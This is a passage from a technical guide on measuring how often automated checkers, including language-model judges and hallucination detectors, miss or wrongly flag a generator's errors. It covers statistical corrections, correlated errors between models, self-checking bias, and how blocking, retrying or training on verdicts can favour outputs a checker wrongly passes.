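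Even a well-chosen checker will tend to miss some kinds of error, such as a small addition or change that reuses the source's vocabulary. Rao and colleagues found that ThinknCheck often accepted false claims because their wording overlapped with the document, especially when its explanation was very short. When they trained it with simple rewards for correct verdicts, it relied on word overlap even more. Reviewers should therefore check some of the passed outputs that closely follow the source's wording, since these are easy to trust.

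A small checker also can't detect when it has been given the wrong source, such as last year's policy. A simple rule can confirm the document's version, date and subject before the model checks claims against it.

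## Measuring the checker's errors and comparing them with the model's

The best checkers on LLM-AggreFact have a balanced accuracy of just under 80%, so they misjudge about one claim in five. Many generators get a much smaller share of their claims wrong, so a checker often has a higher error rate than the model it checks. It can still be useful, because most of its mistakes may be false rejects, which take up someone's time but don't let a wrong claim through.

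### A checker that errs more often than its generator

Suppose a large language model makes 1,000 claims, 10% of which are wrong, and a checker correctly judges 78% of the wrong claims and 78% of the right ones.

| | Checker passes | Checker flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 22 | 78 | 100 |
| Right claims | 702 | 198 | 900 |
| Total | 724 | 276 | 1,000 |

The checker makes mistakes on 220 of the 1,000 claims (22%), more than twice the generator's error rate of 10%. Only 78 of its 276 flags (28%) are correct. But just 22 of the 724 claims it passes (3%) are wrong.

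Whether the checker helps depends on how people use its verdicts. One option is to release only the claims it passes and have someone deal with the rest. Let e be the base error rate, c the catch rate, and r the share of right outputs that the checker passes. Then wrong outputs that pass make up e(1 − c) of all outputs, and right outputs that pass make up (1 − e)r. The error rate among passed outputs is

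e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r]

This is lower than e whenever 1 − c < r, meaning the checker passes a smaller share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones. The condition is equivalent to c + r > 1 and doesn't depend on the base error rate. A checker that flags 30% of outputs at random has c = 0.3 and r = 0.7, which add up to 1, so it leaves the error rate at e. In the example, the sum is 1.56. The excess over 1, here 0.56, is called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on another scale, (1 + J)/2.

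The other option is to treat every verdict as final, for instance by having a program delete each flagged claim. The total number of mistakes, as a share of all outputs, is then e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r). Accepting everything gives a total of e. The checker does better only if

(1 − e)(1 − r) < ec

The left side is the share of outputs that the checker flags wrongly, and the right side is the share it flags correctly, so more than half of its flags have to be correct. With e = 10% and c = 78%, r must be above 91.3%. If r were also 78%, the program would delete 198 right claims for every 78 wrong ones it removed. Davidson and colleagues apply the same standard to checkers.

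Real checkers can fail this test too. In RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, 1,269 of the 16,371 claims (7.8%) are unsupported. The first two rows of this table show the rates that Hobbs and Hinson report for GauntletScore and the better of its two decision models. The other rows follow from those rates.

| | GauntletScore | Decision model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 90.8% | 78.9% |
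| Supported claims passed | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Flags that are correct | 34% | 48% |
| Unsupported claims among those passed | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Checker's own error rate | 14.6% | 8.4% |

Both checkers make more mistakes than the 7.8% they would make by accepting everything, yet both remove most of the unsupported claims. GauntletScore's flags are much more reliable on FactCheck-GPT, where 76% of the claims are unsupported and 91% of its flags are correct, even though it catches slightly fewer unsupported claims and passes fewer supported ones than on RAGTruth. The share of correct flags therefore depends heavily on the material, so a checker's developer can't promise a figure without knowing the base error rate.

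### From single claims to whole responses

The more claims a response contains, the more likely the checker is to falsely flag at least one. Suppose a response has 20 claims, all correct, and the checker falsely flags each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. The response passes with no flags with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it gets at least one flag 64% of the time. The checker in the first example, which falsely flags 22% of correct claims, would flag 99% of such responses. To flag only 5% of these responses, a checker would have to falsely flag only about 0.26% of correct claims.

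False flags tend to cluster, for example in responses with unusual wording, so the share of responses with a flag will usually be somewhat lower than if the flags occurred independently. A team that reviews whole responses should measure that share directly.

Counting flagged responses instead of flagged claims can also make the catch rate look too high. If one of the 20 claims in a response is wrong, the checker may miss it and flag a right claim instead. With a catch rate of 78% and a 5% chance of flagging each right claim, this happens in 14% of such responses. These would be counted as catches, even though the reviewer would be looking at the wrong sentence.

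### Correcting a count of flags

Teams also use checkers to estimate how often a generator is wrong. The simplest way is to count the flags, which in the example gives an error rate of 27.6% when the true rate is 10%. Even a generator that was never wrong would appear wrong 22% of the time. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing evaluations either treat such verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes.

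There is a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The share of outputs that the checker flags, f, combines correct and false flags:

f = ec + (1 − e)(1 − r)

Solving for e gives

e = (f + r − 1) / (c + r − 1)

In the example, this is (0.276 + 0.78 − 1) / (0.78 + 0.78 − 1) = 0.056 / 0.56, or 10%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction whenever a language model does the grading. They show that raw counts overstate low error rates and understate high ones. In the example, the dividing line is an error rate of 50%. Raw counts also shrink the differences between generators. Two generators with error rates of 10% and 20% would have 27.6% and 33.2% of their claims flagged, a gap of 5.6 percentage points instead of 10.

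The correction is sensitive to errors in c and r because it divides by J. If the team had estimated r as 80% instead of 78%, the corrected error rate would have been 13.1%. With an estimate of 75%, it would have been 4.9%.

### Current hallucination rates

The best-known hallucination rates come from the leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations. They are the share of outputs that a checker flagged, uncorrected for the checker's errors. Hobbs and Hinson report that in the table of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. Newer models didn't always have lower rates. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

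To produce these rates, Vectara has each model summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the information in them. A small checker, the commercial version of HHEM, then scores each summary between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary scoring below 0.5 as hallucinated and leaves out articles the model declined to summarise. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, HHEM's open version performed poorly on RAGTruth's summaries. The commercial version may be better, but its errors still affect the published rates.

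HHEM's errors could put the flagged rate far from the true rate. Suppose HHEM flags 12.1% of a model's summaries. If it catches 70% of faulty summaries and passes 95% of sound ones, the true rate of faulty summaries is 10.9%. If it passes only 90% of sound ones, the true rate is 3.5%. If it catches 50% of faulty summaries and passes 97% of sound ones, the true rate is 19.4%. These error rates are invented, but they show why a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is more accurate. If HHEM flags a newer model more often, that model may add more unsupported details, or it may write in a way that HHEM misjudges more often.

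The rates also measure the share of summaries with at least one error, rather than the share of claims that are wrong. If each summary contained ten claims, errors were independent, and HHEM made no mistakes, a rate of 12.1% would mean that about 1.3% of the claims were wrong. The articles are also harder than much everyday material. About half are highly complex, such as passages from technical manuals, and some are very long. A team that wants the base error rate for its own generator has to measure it.

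### Drawing and labelling a test sample

The outputs in a test sample should come from real use, since planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the generator's own. A simple random sample is enough to estimate the base error rate, but it contains few wrong outputs. If 10% are wrong, a sample of 200 will include about 20 wrong outputs. If the checker catches 16 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is 58% to 92%.

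Sampling flagged and passed outputs separately is usually more efficient. Suppose the checker flags 2,760 of 10,000 claims and passes the other 7,240. The team labels 200 of the flagged claims and finds 56 wrong (28%), then labels 400 of the passed claims and finds 12 wrong (3%). Applying these rates to all 10,000 claims gives about 773 wrong claims among those flagged and 217 among those passed. The base error rate is therefore 9.9%, and the catch rate is 773 / 990, or 78%.

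Most of the uncertainty about the catch rate comes from the small number of errors found among passed claims. Finding 12 errors in 400 passed claims is compatible with a true rate of 1.7% to 5.2%, which puts the catch rate between about 67% and 86%. A team that labels only flagged outputs can't estimate the catch rate. Even if a team finds no errors in a sample of 100 passed outputs, the true error rate among all passed outputs could still be about 3%.

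The people who label the outputs should see the reference but not the checker's verdict, which could influence them. They also need a written rule for borderline cases, such as a true statement that the source doesn't contain. A second person should label at least part of the sample independently.

Even rare labelling mistakes can distort the catch rate, because wrong outputs are rare too. In the original example, suppose labellers mistakenly mark 3% of the 900 right claims as wrong. This adds 27 claims to the 100 that really are wrong. The checker correctly passes about 21 of the 27, but these count as misses, so its measured catch rate falls from 78% to 66%. It is therefore worth re-examining every output that the labellers marked wrong and the checker passed.

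A common way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws new samples from the labelled data and recalculates the result each time. It should draw whole responses rather than single claims, because one misunderstanding can affect several claims in the same response. Treating those claims as independent makes the interval too narrow. To compare two checkers, the team should run both on the same outputs and calculate an interval for the difference. Hobbs and Hinson did this for GauntletScore and its better decision model and found a lead of 1.66 points, with an interval of 0.80 to 2.53. The whole interval was above zero, which is clear evidence of a difference.

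### Setting the threshold

Most small checkers output a score, and the team has to choose the threshold below which a claim is flagged. This table shows three possible thresholds for a checker on the same 1,000 claims. Suppose reviewing a flag costs £2 and always resolves the problem. The last two columns give the total cost of reviews and missed errors if each missed error costs £40 or £10.

| Flag scores below | Wrong claims flagged (of 100) | Right claims flagged (of 900) | Balanced accuracy | Cost at £40 | Cost at £10 |
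|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 | 27 | 76.0% | £1,964 | £614 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 198 | 78.0% | £1,432 | £772 |
| 0.8 | 93 | 450 | 71.5% | £1,366 | £1,156 |
| No flags | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | £4,000 | £1,000 |

The 0.5 threshold has the best balanced accuracy, but it isn't the cheapest whether a missed error costs £40 or £10. The team should flag more claims at £40 and fewer at £10. At £10, using the 0.8 threshold costs more than having no checker.

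Raising the threshold flags the claims in another band of scores. This is worthwhile if the share of wrong claims in that band is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error. That ratio is 5% if a missed error costs £40 and 20% if it costs £10. Of the 194 claims scoring between 0.2 and 0.5, 23 (12%) are wrong, so flagging them is worthwhile at £40 but not at £10.

Balanced accuracy is more useful for other purposes, such as choosing a checker to estimate how common a behaviour is, which is the use Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Balanced Accuracy*. For that use, a higher J means the checker dilutes the differences between generators less. Balanced accuracy doesn't account for how much each kind of mistake harms the people who act on the verdicts.

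The team should choose the threshold on one part of its labelled sample and measure the error rates on another, because the threshold that performs best on a sample partly fits that sample's random variation. Hobbs and Hinson finalized their system before running it on any test claims, and they ran the test once. The system scored 80.07% on the examples they used to develop it and 79.51% on the test. The drop was small, but they had thousands of development examples, and with a few hundred it could be much larger.

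### How many labels a checker can save

If people have to label outputs anyway, the team could use their labels to estimate the generator's error rate directly. With 200 random outputs and a true error rate of 10%, the interval extends about 4 percentage points either side of the estimate. If the team instead uses those 200 labels to estimate c and r, then corrects the checker's flags on an unlimited number of other outputs, the interval extends about 10 points either side. Using the checker makes the estimate less precise because the correction divides by J.

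The formula from Lee and colleagues shows when the correction is better than using labels alone. A checker that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs has to be right more than 85% of the time even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are wrong. When 10% of the outputs are wrong, it has to be right about 93% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though a model was on an easier benchmark.

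Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the labels more efficiently. Suppose the checker flags 27.6% of 10,000 outputs. On the 200 labelled outputs, it flags 28%, while people find 10.5% wrong, so it overcounts by 17.5 points. Subtracting this from 27.6% gives an estimate of 10.1%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the checker's verdicts less weight when they don't follow the human labels closely. At the ideal weight, its estimate is never less precise than an estimate from the labels alone.

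Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much any such method can save. They considered methods that use a random sample of labels and are correct on average, and that treat the checker as a black box. At best, the labels become as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the human labels. For the checker in the example,

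ρ² = e(1 − e)J² / [f(1 − f)] = 0.14

so 200 labels are worth about 233.

They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the checker's verdicts are right no more often than the generator's outputs. Even an unlimited number of verdicts then helps no more than doubling the number of labels. In their experiments, the gain stayed below this limit except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

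The limit is less restrictive when checking is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised checker. If the generator is right 90% of the time and the checker correctly judges 95% of both right and wrong outputs, 200 human labels combined with the checker's verdicts measure the generator's accuracy about as precisely as 507 human labels alone. High agreement with people isn't enough by itself, because a checker that passes everything would agree with them 90% of the time in this example and save no labels.

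### Reusing error rates for another generator

A team can reuse the checker's measured error rates for a new generator only if the catch rate and the pass rate for right outputs stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the share of wrong outputs changes, which isn't true of prediction-powered inference. But a new generator may make errors that are harder for the checker to detect, or phrase right answers in ways that the checker tends to reject.

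Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions from multiple subjects. A larger model, Mistral Large, judged the answers. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. Raw counts put Gemma 13 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

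Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can mislead even when the checker's J is similar for both. In mathematics, the two models were almost exactly level, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A company comparing an old generator with a possible replacement should therefore label some outputs from both.

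### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for checkers whose verdicts train a model, and most of it applies to other checkers too. This table adapts the protocol to the example with 600 labelled claims. The figures for missing verdicts and deliberate attacks are also invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Checker, version and settings | Small checking model, version 2.1, flags scores below 0.5 |
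| What it judges | Single claims, each against the full policy document |
| Whose outputs, and when | The current generator, November 2026 |
| Catch rate, with interval | 78% (67% to 86%) |
| Right claims passed, with interval | 78% (76% to 79%) |
| Outputs that got no verdict | 1.2% |
| Results of deliberate attempts to fool it | Passed 9 of 50 wrong claims written for this purpose |
| How people made and audited the labels | Two labellers, with a third for disagreements |

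The two error rates belong in separate rows because readers need both to work out the results for a different base error rate. For a checker used in training, Gupta and Joshi ask for these rates at the start and end of training, since the model's outputs change in between. They also ask for a trusted measure of success beside the checker's scores, so readers can see whether the model really improved. To repeat the analysis, other researchers need the individual verdicts and the code.

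Fiedler adds that a report should specify whether its error rates are raw counts or corrected estimates, and which sources of random variation the intervals cover. A comparison between generators should also give the difference in J, with an interval. If J is low or differs a lot between the generators, Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

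## Testing whether the checker misses the errors the model makes

A developer's published catch rate comes from a particular collection of mistakes, often made by older or weaker models. A company that adopts the checker needs to know the catch rate for its own generator's mistakes, and that rate can be much lower. Suppose the insurer's generator wrongly writes that customers have 30 days to claim, because most policies in its training data allow 30 days. A checker that relies on what it learned in training has probably seen similar policies, so it will tend to pass the error. A benchmark made of other kinds of mistakes wouldn't reveal this.

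### How much the two error rates leave open

Suppose a generator and a checker separately answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The generator gets 100 wrong and the checker gets 50 wrong. The checker flags the generator's answer whenever their answers differ, so it misses an error exactly when both get the question wrong.

If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the checker will be wrong on about 5% of the generator's 100 mistakes, so it will miss about 5 and catch about 95. But if all 50 of the checker's mistakes are on questions the generator also gets wrong, it will catch only 50. Both models are wrong on 0.5% of the 1,000 questions in the first case and 5% in the second, although each model's own error rate is the same in both cases.

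Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for this joint error:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated and positive if they tend to fall on the same questions. In the example, the first term is 0.005 and the square root is 0.065. A correlation of 0.3 therefore gives a joint error of about 2.5%, so the checker misses about 25 of the 100 mistakes. With these error rates, ρ can't exceed 0.69, because the joint error can't be larger than the smaller error rate.

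A less accurate checker can therefore catch more mistakes. One with an error rate of 8% and no correlation with the generator would miss only 8 of the 100 mistakes. It would also flag 72 of the 900 right answers, while the more accurate checker, with a correlation of 0.3, would flag 25 of them.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had every model check the solutions of all 15 without an answer key. To compare generators fairly, the researchers calculated catch rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

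Catch rates fell as the generators got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the mistakes made by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, which may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the checkers showed the same trend in all three subjects.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious errors. When a strong model overlooks a case early in a solution, the later steps tend to be consistent with the mistake, so the solution looks sound.

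When the solutions came from strong generators, GPT-4o was only slightly better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering out wrong ones, and neither checker raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 percentage points. Harder problems made the checkers reject more right solutions. The checkers often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer was more likely to be wrong.

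Most older benchmarks for checkers contain mistakes by models that are now weak. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest models of the time. The problems came from recent mathematics olympiads, and experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions.

One task was to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to check mathematical steps, had scored 78.3 on an older benchmark, ProcessBench, but scored only 37.3 on the new one. A checker that handled half the right solutions and half the wrong ones correctly would score 50. The new problems were also harder, so stronger generators explain only part of the drop. GPT-5 did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps.

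The weakest checkers failed because they approved nearly every step. A company that upgraded its generator might not notice this failure, because staff would see fewer flags and hardly any false ones. They could easily conclude that the new generator was more accurate and the checker more reliable.

### Models that check their own answers

The generator is often the strongest model a company has, which is a reason to use it as the checker too. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested self-checking in six open models, all fairly small, with questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows an abnormality. When these models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average.

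Such a high figure could mean that the models accept almost anything. To test this, the researchers had each model judge wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation that didn't identify which model had written them. They then adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how easily each generator's errors were accepted. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than the others', with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53.

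Suppose a model accepts 60% of another model's errors, so the odds of acceptance are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises the odds for its own errors to about 3.5, so it accepts 78% of them. With an odds ratio of 8.53, it accepts 93%.

Jin and colleagues tested one possible remedy, which is to have the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer. On questions that a model had got wrong, the new answer matched the original error, or was compatible with it, 79% of the time.

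The evidence on larger models is more mixed. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other two models'. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Some of Gemini's errors were evidently hard for any checker to catch, so a test that compared only Gemini's errors with one other model's could exaggerate Gemini's bias towards its own work.

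Pandit and colleagues also found that each of the three models generally judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low standard, because a model that approved every step it wrote would judge the same share correctly as it had written correctly. The models generally did better than that, but the result doesn't show that they judge their own work reliably.

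### Independent programs that failed together

A natural response is to use a checker from a different maker. Software engineers had the same idea long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write programs for the same task, and the system runs all the programs on each input and uses the majority's answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

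In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Programs had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran each one on a million more.

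The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If their failures had been independent, there would have been fewer than 130 such tests, given how often each program failed. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Separating the students between two universities didn't prevent common faults, since all those that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different arrangements. The researchers didn't think the specification was to blame. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people who have never met can make the same mistakes on them.

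Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated their experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. A second or third check can therefore be worth having even when errors are correlated, but assuming independence would overstate its value.

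### Panels and models from other families

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared errors somewhat more often, but accurate models also tended to share errors with each other, even when they came from different companies.

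A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. A model from Google and one from another company, Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel of models adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, as entailment classifiers do. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

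A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges with average correlation ρ, it is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The panel of nine was therefore worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes

Five of the judges would already provide 1.96 votes. Adding more judges can't raise the number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6, unless the new judges make different errors from the old ones.

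All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9%). If the judges had erred independently, they would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent votes when the task was to choose the better of two responses.

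The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. On a second collection of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. This looks worse than Ron and colleagues' result, partly because they compared their trios with the average program instead of the best one. Kohli's best judge was also a different model in each collection, and a team without labelled data can't know in advance which model will be best. A panel can protect such a team from relying on a poor judge, but a few hundred labels would do more, since they would identify the best judge.

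Choosing a checker from another family can reduce the correlation without reducing the number of errors that get through. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge the same claims, and read each model's judgment from its internal activations using simple classifiers called probes. They measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. Here p₁ and p₂ in the formula are the shares of false claims that each model accepts.

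| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| First type of probe: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| First type: false claims both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Second type of probe: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Second type: false claims both accept | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both types of probe, errors were less correlated across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, and it rose slightly with the second type. This is because, according to the formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the joint error, and the models' own error rates accounted for the rest. The joint error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so a company that picks a checker mainly because it comes from another family is focusing on the smaller factor.

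These figures may not apply exactly to checkers that give text verdicts, although the average correlation between text verdicts was similar. The models also judged fixed claims rather than each other's outputs, and Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

A second model can still reveal errors that the generator's own confidence doesn't. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable the generator's answer was according to a second model, without prompting that model for a verdict. In the paper's example, the generator gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model assigns that year a low probability. On a broad set of exam questions, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared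 with 59% for the generator's own uncertainty. The tests covered only models with up to eight billion parameters, and the generator's own uncertainty sometimes worked better on trivia questions. Still, the method takes little compute, and the results give some reason to choose a checker that is a different model from the generator when two candidates are equally accurate.

### Giving the checker different information

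The insurer's rule for deadlines catches the incorrect "30 days" because it reads the number 28 from the customer's record. The rule contains no assumption about how long such periods usually are, so it can't share the generator's assumption. A language model used as the checker can get some of the same benefit if it is given the record or a tool that recomputes figures.

In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how far this can go when the same model generates and checks the work. The model attempted each of a set of long office tasks ten times, producing work such as reports and spreadsheets based on many files. Two new sessions of the model then examined the results. One investigated points where the attempts differed, and the other looked for errors in points where they agreed. Both could open the source files and run calculations, and both had written instructions on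 common faults, such as a growth rate that doesn't cover the years in its label.

In one example, the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts give 100 million dollars and a third gives 120 million, so a majority vote would choose 100 million dollars. The first session finds that this figure comes from a draft and that the final report gives the higher one. The second finds that the amount is in euros, not dollars, an error all three attempts made.

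The table shows how much each method improved the average score over a single attempt, across five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among the ten attempts | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Checker with files and tools only | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| VeriHarness, choosing one attempt | 4.4 points | 4.1 points |
| VeriHarness, also correcting it | 6.2 points | 6.4 points |

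About half the gain from choosing an attempt came from access to the files and tools. The rest came from how the system organised the work and from the instructions on what to look for. A company that only adds the handbook to its checker's prompt may therefore gain less than it hopes.

Many shared errors still survived. On tasks from banking, law and consulting, when all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. In about 70% of the shared errors that the checker let through, it had tested a correct earlier result, and the error was in a later step. Recomputing a value can also repeat the original mistake, for example by adding up the same wrong column. When the researchers had the system improve its own instructions by studying past failures, it added a warning not to treat a recomputation as confirmation just because it matches the attempts.

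Jin and colleagues also got modestly better results by changing the question they asked their models. When a second attempt at a problem gave a different answer, the model turned the disagreement into a narrow question about the image, such as whether a mark is on the left or the right. A fresh session answered that question without seeing either proposed answer, and its answer decided the verdict. This withdrew 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

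Together these results suggest that a team should give its checker better information and more specific questions before looking for a checker from a different maker. However, the results come from separate studies with different tasks and measures. Zhang and colleagues didn't try a checker from another model family, and Gorbett and colleagues didn't give their models documents. A team can test both changes on the same errors from its own generator to see which helps the checker catch more of them.

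### A test to run

The test needs about 100 of the generator's own mistakes and 200 of its right outputs, all from real use.

1. People label random outputs, again without seeing the checker's verdicts, until they have enough mistakes. If 10% of outputs are wrong, this takes about 1,000 outputs.
2. The team runs the checker on all 300 outputs and calculates the catch rate. If it is far below the published figure, the checker is a poor match for this generator.
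3. The team collects about 100 mistakes by another model on the same questions, such as the generator's predecessor, and runs the checker on these too. A lower catch rate on the current generator's mistakes means that they are harder for this checker, perhaps because it shares them.
4. If the checker can answer questions itself, it does so without seeing the generator's outputs. The team counts how often it gives the same wrong answer, which is a direct sign of shared error.
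5. The team then tests four versions of the checker on the original 300 outputs: the current model and one from another family, each with and without the source document.

Suppose the insurer does this and gets the following invented results:

| Checker | Wrong replies caught (of 100) | Right replies flagged (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's family, no document | 48 | 18 |
| Another family, no document | 55 | 19 |
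| Generator's family, with the policy | 83 | 15 |
| Another family, with the policy | 86 | 16 |

Giving the first model the document adds 35 catches, while switching to a model from another family adds only 7. To judge whether a difference could be chance, the team should look at the replies on which two checkers disagree. If the second model caught 12 mistakes that the first missed, and missed 5 that the first caught, the 95% interval for its advantage runs from about −1 to 15. That interval includes zero, so the 7 extra catches are weak evidence that the second model is better. The gain of 35 from adding the document is far too large to be chance.

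Someone should then read the mistakes that all four versions missed. If several involve the same problem, such as an exception in another clause, the team can write a rule for it or include the missing clause in the checker's input. A person may need to review the kinds of replies that contain the remaining mistakes.

Between labelled tests, the team can look for contradictions without using labels. It gives both models pairs of opposite claims, such as "a five-day trip booked four days ahead needs approval" and "a five-day trip booked four days ahead doesn't need approval". Only one claim in each pair can be true, so if both models accept both, they have accepted the same false claim.

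Gorbett and colleagues show that counting contradictions misses some shared errors. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs both also accept the true one. Counting contradictions finds the shared errors in those 6 pairs. It misses the other 4, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as agreement on the truth. A model that rarely contradicts itself can therefore still share many errors with the generator, so finding no contradictions is not a reason to skip the labelled test.

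The team should repeat that test whenever it changes either model or trains the generator on the checker's verdicts, since such training can lead the generator to make more of the errors that the checker misses.

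## Combining checks and acting on the verdict

A checker that is safe in one use can do harm in another, because some uses favour outputs that the checker wrongly accepts. If the insurer's system only shows staff a warning beside a doubtful reply, the checker's mistakes don't affect which replies the generator writes. If the system keeps generating replies until one passes, the generator has several chances to produce a wrong reply that the checker accepts. If the insurer trains the generator on the checker's verdicts, the generator can learn to write such replies. The table orders the common uses by how strongly they select for these replies, from weakest to strongest.

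| Use | What the system does | How it favours false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Shows staff the reply with any flags | It doesn't, though staff may read unflagged replies less carefully |
| Block | Withholds flagged replies | A wrong reply gets one chance to pass |
| Escalate | Sends doubtful replies to a stronger checker or a person | A wrong reply gets one chance and has to score well |
| Retry | Generates again until a reply passes | Each attempt is a new chance |
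| Pick the best of many | Delivers the reply with the highest score | Wrong replies that score unusually well win |
| Train | Makes passed replies more likely in future | The generator can learn what passes |

### Blocking

Blocking outputs that fail a check can do harm simply because the check rejects some correct ones. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined a coding agent whose patches were reviewed by a language model. Delivering every patch solved 32.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Delivering only patches that the reviewer scored above 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the system withheld some correct patches and had no second attempt. A company might accept that loss if a wrong patch would do serious harm, but it should know about the loss in advance.

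One way to limit the loss of correct outputs is to choose the threshold using outputs known to be right. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) did this with 100 valid mathematical proofs, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. To allow for chance, the procedure set the threshold at the second-highest score among the 100, and the system rejected only proofs that scored higher.

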